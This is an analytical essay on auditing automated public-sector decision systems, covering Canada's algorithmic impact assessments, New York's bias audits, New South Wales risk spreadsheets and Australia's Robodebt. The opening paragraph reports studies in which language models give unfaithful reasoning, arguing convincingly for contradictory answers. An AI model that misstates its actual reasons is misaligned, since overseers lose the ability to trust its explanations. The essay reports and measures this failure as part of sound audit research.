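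Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found much lower rates in 2025 using ordinary questions without hints. They asked models whether one thing was larger than another, then separately asked the reverse. A model that answers yes to both and argues convincingly each time can't be giving its real reasons in both cases. The rate of this unfaithful reasoning ranged from 13% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The two experiments measure different failures, so a low rate in one doesn't guarantee a low rate in the other. These models are all now old, and a department should test the one it uses.

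The housing department could take 200 letters, correct the fact that each one gives as the reason, and run the claims again. If 170 of the flags disappear, the stated reasons pass this test 85% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 89%. The department should then change facts that the letters don't mention, such as the postcode. If flags also disappear then, the letters are omitting facts that affect the result.

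A decision can be wrong even when its explanation is faithful. The system did flag the claimant because of the £1,800, but she was still entitled to her benefit.

### A simpler model or an explained complex one

The department could avoid much of this testing with a model that people can read directly. For example, a scorecard might give three points for an income difference, two for a recent move and one for a late form, and flag any claim with five or more points. A caseworker could calculate the result by hand, and the reason given in the letter would be the actual calculation.

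Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that organisations should use such interpretable models for high-stakes decisions from the outset. Mike discusses this position alongside the limits of LIME and SHAP. A simpler model used to explain a complex one must sometimes give different results, or it could replace the complex model. Rudin also argues that complex models are often hardly more accurate when the data are meaningful facts such as income and age.

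Readable models can expose faults that accuracy tests miss. In an American project to predict deaths from pneumonia, a rule-based model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. They had died less often in the records because hospitals gave them more intensive care. The researchers noticed the rule because they could read it, and they decided against using a more accurate neural network, which might have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing.

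An Oxford Law Blogs post (2026) argues that Britain should require credit decision systems to be explainable by design. This would shift the burden from consumers, who otherwise have to demand reasons, to companies. The argument is stronger for housing benefit, because a borrower can try another lender but a claimant has only one housing department.

The main objection is that a simple model may make more mistakes. Suppose a scorecard catches the same 4,000 unsound claims as the complex housing model but wrongly flags 1,300 valid ones instead of 1,000. If nobody reviews the flags, another 300 people lose their payments. At the earlier rate of 2%, six more families lose their homes, and a better explanation does little to make up for that.

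Caseworkers' review can change which system leads to fewer wrongful suspensions. If they catch 30% of the complex model's wrong flags, 700 wrongful suspensions remain. If clearer reasons help them catch 50% of the scorecard's wrong flags, 650 remain. The scorecard leads to fewer than 700 if they catch more than about 46% of its wrong flags. The department can measure both catch rates in a trial. It shouldn't assume that clearer reasons help, because people sometimes trust a wrong output more when it comes with an explanation.

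Simple models have other limits. A scorecard with 200 rules is not easy to read, and claimants can learn to keep their scores just below the level that triggers a flag. Scorecards also can't process letters or medical reports, so a department may need a language model for these. In that case, staff should base the stated reason on facts they have checked in the file, not on the model's account of its own reasoning.

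For decisions that stop essential income, the supplier of a complex model should have to prove that it works better than an interpretable one. The department could ask for a good interpretable model trained on the same data and compare the decisions reached with each model after human review. If the difference is small, claimants gain more from a reason they can rely on than from the complex model's slight advantage.

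### What an audit can establish without explanations

An auditor can find serious faults in a model that nobody can explain, for example by comparing outcomes between groups. Of the 500 housing flags on people with irregular earnings, 300, or 60%, are wrong, compared with about 16% of the other 4,500. The auditor needs only the flags, each claimant's group and the confirmed results. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions made a similar comparison in 2024 for a model that selects Universal Credit claims for fraud checks, and found that the model wrongly selected people from some groups more often than others.

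The results have to come from proper investigations. If the auditor counts only mistakes that claimants successfully challenged, groups that rarely appeal will seem to suffer few mistakes.

The auditor can also test the model by changing one fact at a time. If altering only the postcode changes the flag on 400 of 10,000 claims, the model uses the postcode, even if its developers say otherwise. This test can miss indirect effects, because a model might use the length of a tenancy or the name of an employer as a proxy for the postcode. Comparing outcomes across districts would still reveal the difference, but might not identify its cause.

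To find unsound claims that the system missed, an auditor has to investigate some that it didn't flag. Suppose 10 out of a random 1,000 unflagged claims prove to be unsound. The auditor can then estimate that the system missed about 950 unsound claims among all 95,000 it didn't flag, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 500 to 1,700. From this, the department can estimate that the system catches about four in five unsound claims.

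Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that testing inputs and outputs isn't enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors may overlook rare failures, and they often can't tell developers what to fix without access to the model's internal workings, training data and documentation. Outcome tests also can't show why a particular claimant's payment stopped. But if 60% of the flags on people with irregular earnings are wrong, the department has enough evidence to stop suspending their payments automatically while its developers look for the cause.

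## How assessments are carried out in practice

Since April 2019, Canadian departments have had to publish their completed assessments, which lets outsiders read how teams answered the questions. Most other procedures don't require publication, so much of the evidence about how teams carry out assessments comes from Canada.

### Canada's published assessments

Departments were slow to start submitting assessments. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites a newspaper report that they had submitted only one, which came from the Treasury Board itself. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, later counted five. The three officials explained that the rules covered only systems developed or bought after April 2020, the pandemic had taken up staff, and some departments may not have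 known about the rules. Kaye's *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* reports 22 assessments by August 2024, nearly half of them from the immigration department, IRCC.

That is far fewer than the 409 systems in the federal AI register of November 2025, but the gap doesn't show that departments skipped hundreds of assessments. A system needs an assessment only if it makes or supports decisions about people, so many of the registered systems may not need one. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed the register and found that departments use 86% of the systems internally, which leaves about 57 others. Someone would have to check the systems one by one to find out which need an assessment, and this would be difficult from the register alone because its entries rarely describe how staff use the outputs.

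IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a written answer to a member of parliament, lists the seven assessments the department had published by then. All seven systems were rated Level II, and three didn't use AI. IRCC added that nobody had found it in breach of the directive and that it had received a perfect score for compliance in a government management review. That score doesn't show that Level II was the right rating for each system. Several of the tools do similar work, so the identical ratings don't prove that IRCC rated its systems too low either.

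### A work-permit assessment from answers to duties

In September 2023, IRCC published an assessment of two tools that sort applications for work permits from people already in Canada. The tools approve the eligibility of routine applicants and send the rest to officers, who also make the final decision on every application. The rules come from staff, not from machine learning. The Government of Canada prints the points beside each answer, and the raw score of 52 breaks down as follows:

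| Area | Points | Largest contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 9 | Very high stakes (4); intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation (3) |
| Algorithm | 0 | Not a trade secret; not hard to explain |
| Decision | 1 | Immigration services |
| Impact | 20 | Assessments that need judgement (4); developers and users in different parts of the department (4) |
| Data | 22 | Personal information (4); several data sources (4); links to other IT systems (4) |
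| **Total** | **52** | |

Only 7 of the 52 points come from the questions about how the decision affects applicants. IRCC rated the effects on their rights, dignity, health and economic interests as "little to no impact", which scored one point each. Its answer that the effects are reversible added one point, and its answer that some could last for months or longer added two.

These ratings are hard to reconcile with the answer that the stakes are very high. IRCC says the tools can approve an applicant's eligibility but can't refuse anyone or recommend a refusal, so they don't cause the harm of a refusal. It made the same point about its visitor-visa system (IRCC, 2022). This is a good reason to rate the tools below a system that rejects people, but a weaker reason to give them the lowest rating in all four areas. Sorting can affect how long someone waits, and a person whose permit is about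 to expire may lose a job offer in the meantime.

The choice could have changed the level. If each step up the four-step scale adds one point, rating all four effects "very high" would have added 12 points, bringing the total to 64 of the 126 points then available (50.8%), just inside Level III. More moderate ratings would have left the system at Level II.

Another answer depends on what "secret" means. IRCC said the algorithm would not be a "(trade) secret", which earned no points, but it also wrote that the public may not see the rules, to protect the integrity of the immigration system. Someone using the everyday sense of "secret" would have answered yes.

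Of IRCC's 35 mitigation points, 24 were for procedural fairness measures, such as audit trails and a way to challenge decisions. IRCC also reported that it tests data for bias and manages outdated data, but that the documents about this work aren't public, so outside readers can't learn what the bias tests found.

Level II required one expert review, which IRCC could replace by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. IRCC also had to analyse the effects on different groups, tell applicants about the automation and explain any refusal. It left the final decision to officers, which Level II did not require.

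### What independent readers found

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compares the assessment of IRCC's visitor-visa system with what applicants wrote on Reddit. Only nine of the 65 risk questions call for a long written answer. The assessment gives little detail about which facts the system uses or how it separates simple applications from complex ones, and it rates the effects on applicants' rights as "little to no impact".

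The expert review was more informative. Reviewers from Canada's National Research Council identified the model as a decision tree, which is fairly easy to read, and explained how IRCC trained and tested it. They suggested trying more complex models, but IRCC kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain. The reviewers focused on the modelling, though, and hardly examined how officers decide applications after the system has sorted them.

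On Reddit, applicants tried to work out the criteria from one another's refusals. They also compared waiting times, and one reported that the official estimate had risen from about 210 days to over 390. Some had a job offer or hoped their parents could come before a baby was born. These posts can't show that the sorting system caused the delays, since a backlog would have the same effect and people with bad experiences may be more likely to post. But they show that waiting is itself a serious harm, which an assessor who considers only refusals can miss. Similarly, some housing claimants could lose their homes if the department put their claims at the back of the queue, even if it never suspended a payment.

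*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticises another Canadian assessment, of a tool that reads employee reviews, for asking subjective yes-or-no questions with no room to elaborate. The work-permit assessment partly avoids this problem because IRCC had to give reasons for each of its ratings of the effects on applicants. Without those reasons, outsiders could not have seen that the low ratings depended on the tools being unable to refuse applications.

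Supporting documents can reveal more than the questionnaire. Kaye reports that IRCC published a fuller analysis of a youth work-permit tool's effects by gender, age and other characteristics. Lawyers learned from it that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how the tool sorts applicants. Will Tao, an immigration lawyer who has criticised the assessments, called the publication "unheard of".

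Benoit Deshaies, one of the officials in charge of the questionnaire, told Kaye that the assessments vary in quality but have improved. IT departments often completed the early ones alone. He and his colleague Dawn Hall recommend also involving lawyers and specialists in the service concerned, and Hall says this approach has improved assessments at IRCC.

### How the Canadian scoring has changed

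An archived early version of the questionnaire, which the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)* preserves, had about 57 questions and took 35 minutes. It gave separate scores for effects on people, effects on government, data management, procedural fairness and complexity. Later versions replaced these with one risk score and one mitigation score, and the Government of Canada has lengthened the questionnaire since then:

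| Version | Risk questions | Mitigation questions | Maximum risk score | Maximum mitigation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 48 | 33 | – | – |
| In use in 2024 | 51 | 34 | 126 | 46 |
| May 2026 | 65 | 41 | 169 | 77 |

The weights have also changed since the 2024 version, which the Government of Canada describes on an older page. The section about the system itself earned no points then and is now worth up to 17. Consultation has risen from 2 of 46 mitigation points to 10 of 77, which gives departments more reason to talk to the people their systems affect. The impact section's share of risk points has fallen from 33% to 31%.

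Readers can't directly compare scores from different years because the maximum score has changed. A system with 40 risk points used to be at Level II, with 32% of the maximum, but the same points are now 24% of the maximum, which puts it at Level I. If a department repeated the assessment, the system would drop a level unless the new questions added at least three points.

Officials also tried to make senior managers more responsible for the answers. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that an assistant deputy minister approve each assessment before publication and confirm in a separate report that the system complies with the directive. The Government of Canada's current online guidance requires departments to approve their assessments. The secretariat also proposed asking whether a system's effectiveness outweighs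 its possible effects on people, and how serious it would be if the system wrongly included or overlooked someone. The second question would suit the housing system well, because that system does most of its harm by wrongly flagging people.

At the time of the third review, the secretariat had never disciplined anyone for breaking the directive. A senior official's signature makes it clearer who is accountable, but someone still has to check the answers in the assessment.

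### Whether different assessors agree

A standard procedure should give similar ratings no matter who applies it. Researchers have rarely tested this for AI by having several teams assess the same system. Canada publishes only one set of answers for each system, so its published assessments can't be used to compare teams' ratings.

The nearest evidence concerns legal classification. In 2023, the German organisation appliedAI assessed 106 business uses of AI under the draft AI Act. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and couldn't classify the other 40%. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), Bill Marino, Rosco Hunter and colleagues had legal experts score how well 120 documents about fictional AI systems complied with the Act. The experts' agreement was moderate, at about 0.65 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, even though they had the same training and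 read the same documents. Project teams would probably agree less, because they also have to find the facts.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security staff use to rate software flaws, is a closer comparison with Canada's questionnaire. Staff answer fixed questions, and a formula turns their answers into a severity score. Julia Wunder and colleagues asked 59 users to rate flaws they had already rated in an earlier survey. Although the formula was the same, 68% of them answered differently enough the second time to change the severity rating.

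Experts can also disagree much more than their managers realise. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe in *Noise* (2021) how underwriters at an insurance company priced the same risks independently. Two underwriters' prices typically differed by 55% of their average, while executives had expected about 10%. If the average was £1,000, for example, one underwriter would quote £725 and the other £1,275.

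Structured forms can still improve on general judgement. In a 1999 study of American child protection, Christopher Baird and colleagues had several people assess the same case files with three tools. On a scale where 0 is chance, agreement was about 0.56 for a tool that adds points for facts linked to later abuse, and about 0.18 for the two tools based on expert consensus. The more reliable tool depended mostly on facts that assessors could look up in the file. By analogy, two assessors will probably agree on whether the housing system uses personal data, but may well disagree on whether its effects are "moderate" or "high".

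Two assessors can give the same rating in most cases and still agree little more often than they would by chance. Suppose two officers each rate 90% of AI uses low-risk and the rest high-risk. If they chose at random in these proportions, they would still agree on 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 85%, their agreement covers only 3 of the 18 percentage points between chance and perfect agreement, a chance-corrected score of about 0.17. A government that wants to know whether its form works should have two teams independently rate a few dozen systems, including enough risky ones, and publish the chance-corrected score.

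### The 30-minute assessment in New South Wales

The Australian state of New South Wales has tried to reduce disagreement and delay in AI risk assessments. According to iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"*, the state's Office for AI replaced "lengthy, subjective self-assessments" with a spreadsheet it designed with Data61, part of Australia's national science agency. The office says assessments now take less than 30 minutes instead of days.

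Low-risk systems can proceed quickly. The spreadsheet automatically classes some uses as high-risk, including public chatbots that collect sensitive personal information or influence advice. High-risk uses need privacy, security, legal and accessibility checks before launch, and go to an AI Review Committee for independent oversight. Agencies don't have to reassess existing systems that haven't changed much.

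The automatic triggers are the best part of this design because they depend on facts, such as whether a chatbot collects health information, so a team can't avoid the high rating by arguing that the consequences would only be moderate. But someone on the project still enters those facts, and a team that wants to launch next month has a reason to decide that its chatbot provides "information" instead of advice. Half an hour is also too short to find out what happens to people after a mistake, so the housing team could complete the form without learning that 20 families lose their homes.

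The office has a good answer to part of this criticism, because a fast form leaves more time for risky systems. If a government assesses 200 uses a year, cutting each assessment from two days to half an hour saves nearly 390 working days. Suppose 20 of those uses are high-risk and teams wrongly rate 10 of them as low. If outside staff spent two days on each of 40 uses chosen at random from the 190 rated low, they would have a 91% chance of finding at least one of the ten. This would use 80 of the days saved and would also discourage teams from understating risks. The iTnews account includes no error rates from the office, so the claim is only about time saved, and nothing yet shows whether the ratings are as accurate as before.

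Governments can also save time by sharing work. After pilots of a fundamental-rights assessment for algorithms, the Government of the Netherlands (2024) recommended better coordination between public bodies, especially when several municipalities use the same algorithm. Each municipality would still need to consider its own staffing and residents.

### Outside audits in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated tools to select candidates to have an independent auditor check those tools for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

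The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. The city sets no minimum, so an employer may publish this result and continue using the tool.

Few employers published anything in the first months. In a 2024 paper, Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues reported that 155 student investigators looked for documents from 391 employers and found audit results from 18 and notices from 13. The law covers a tool only if it replaces or substantially assists human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. The researchers therefore couldn't tell whether an employer without an audit was breaking the law, had no such tool or believed its tool was exempt.

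Later findings on enforcement were worse. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city department in charge had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but state auditors who reviewed the same companies found at least 17 possible cases. The department agreed with most of the comptroller's recommendations. Relying on complaints was always likely to fail, because rejected applicants usually can't tell that software was involved or that nobody had audited it.

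Most of the failure happened before any audit began, when employers decided whether they needed one, so these results don't show that outside auditors are worse than a project's own team.

How auditors are chosen and paid also affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the auditors who checked their pollution, and these auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment in which a randomly selected group of factories had auditors who were assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to repeat checks. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. Emissions are easier to remeasure than effects on rights, but the experiment is strong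 evidence that departments should not choose who reviews their AI systems.

### Language models that draft or score assessments

Language models could speed up assessments further or provide a cheap second opinion. Viviane Herdel, Sanja Šćepanović and colleagues built *ExploreGen* (2024), which has a model propose uses of an AI technology and classify their risk under the AI Act. AI practitioners judged 94.5% of its classifications for facial recognition to be accurate. However, they were reviewing the model's answers, and people who see an answer first tend to agree with it.

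*AIReg-Bench* provides a better test, because the legal experts scored the documents without seeing the models' answers. The best models of 2025 had an agreement above 0.8 with the experts' median score, on a scale that penalises large differences more than small ones. On this task, a model can agree with the median more closely than the experts agree with one another. Newer models would probably do better.

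But a language model had written the documents, with deliberate faults for the experts to find. A real team may leave out the awkward fact. If the housing department never mentions that its income records arrive a month late, neither a lawyer nor a model can discover the delay from the form. A model is better suited to finding contradictions within the answers, such as stakes rated very high alongside "little to no impact" on applicants.

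Suppose a model checks the 190 low ratings in the New South Wales example and flags 8 of the 10 that are wrong and 18 of the 180 that are right. Following up all 26 at two days each takes 52 days and finds 8 high-risk uses. The random check of 40 uses takes 80 days and finds about 2 on average. The model would make much better use of staff time, but a government would still need a small random check to find out what the model misses.

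Using a model to draft an assessment is riskier than using it to check one. Deshaies and Hall found that assessments improved when departments brought in lawyers and specialists in the service. A team that accepts a fluent draft from a model may skip those conversations, and readers of the finished form won't be able to tell. If the department then checks the form with the same model, the model will probably miss whatever it left out of the draft. It would be safer for the team to write its own answers first and then have a different model challenge them.

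### Where an assessment could have stopped Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good test of these procedures because a royal commission documented how officials made their decisions. Between 2015 and 2019, the Department of Human Services took people's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income recipients had reported while on benefits.

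For example, a person might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half. Their earnings total A$13,000, an average of A$500 a fortnight over the year. The department would conclude that this person had hidden A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$6,500 in all, even though every report was accurate. If the person couldn't prove otherwise, often with payslips from years earlier, the department demanded money back. It unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

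Australia's present AI assessment would probably have excluded the scheme at the first step, because its calculation, a division by 26, isn't AI. Canada's directive covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement, including systems that match data from different sources, so a Canadian department would have had to assess such a scheme. Three of the seven early assessments by Canada's immigration department (IRCC) were for systems without AI.

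If the Australian procedure had applied, the scheme's risk should have been rated High. Demands for money that people don't owe are a major harm, and across hundreds of thousands of cases they were almost certain. A High rating would have put a senior executive or board in charge and required a yearly review, but it wouldn't have banned the scheme. The department also expected large savings, which officials would have weighed heavily in the scheme's favour.

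A test on old cases would have exposed the fault. Staff could have taken a few hundred people whose fortnightly payslips they already had, calculated their debts by averaging, and checked the results against the payslips. This would have immediately shown large false debts for people with irregular work. However, a department that fills in its own form can claim to have tested the data-matching software, which did match the records as intended. The error was in the assumption that people earn the same amount every fortnight.

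The best chance to stop Robodebt was the legal check. In late 2014, government lawyers advised that income averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 nevertheless stated that no change in the law was necessary. Officials who wrote that for cabinet would probably also have ticked "legal authority confirmed" on an assessment form. The form would have been an effective check only if the department had to attach the legal advice and someone outside the department had to read it before approving the scheme.

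An annual review offered another chance to stop the scheme. From 2017, tribunal members ruled in individual cases that averaging alone didn't prove a debt. The department didn't appeal, so no court examined the issue then, and the department kept using the method on other people. A reviewer who had access to those rulings could have recommended ending the scheme more than two years before the government ended it, but one who saw only the department's figures for debts and savings might have recommended expanding it.

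At the time, the department defended averaging as a long-standing practice. Staff had used it before, but the commission found that the new scheme relied on it far more heavily and with much less human checking. In November 2023, the government accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, some only in principle. Two of the recommendations were to consider a consistent legal framework for automated government services and a body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions.
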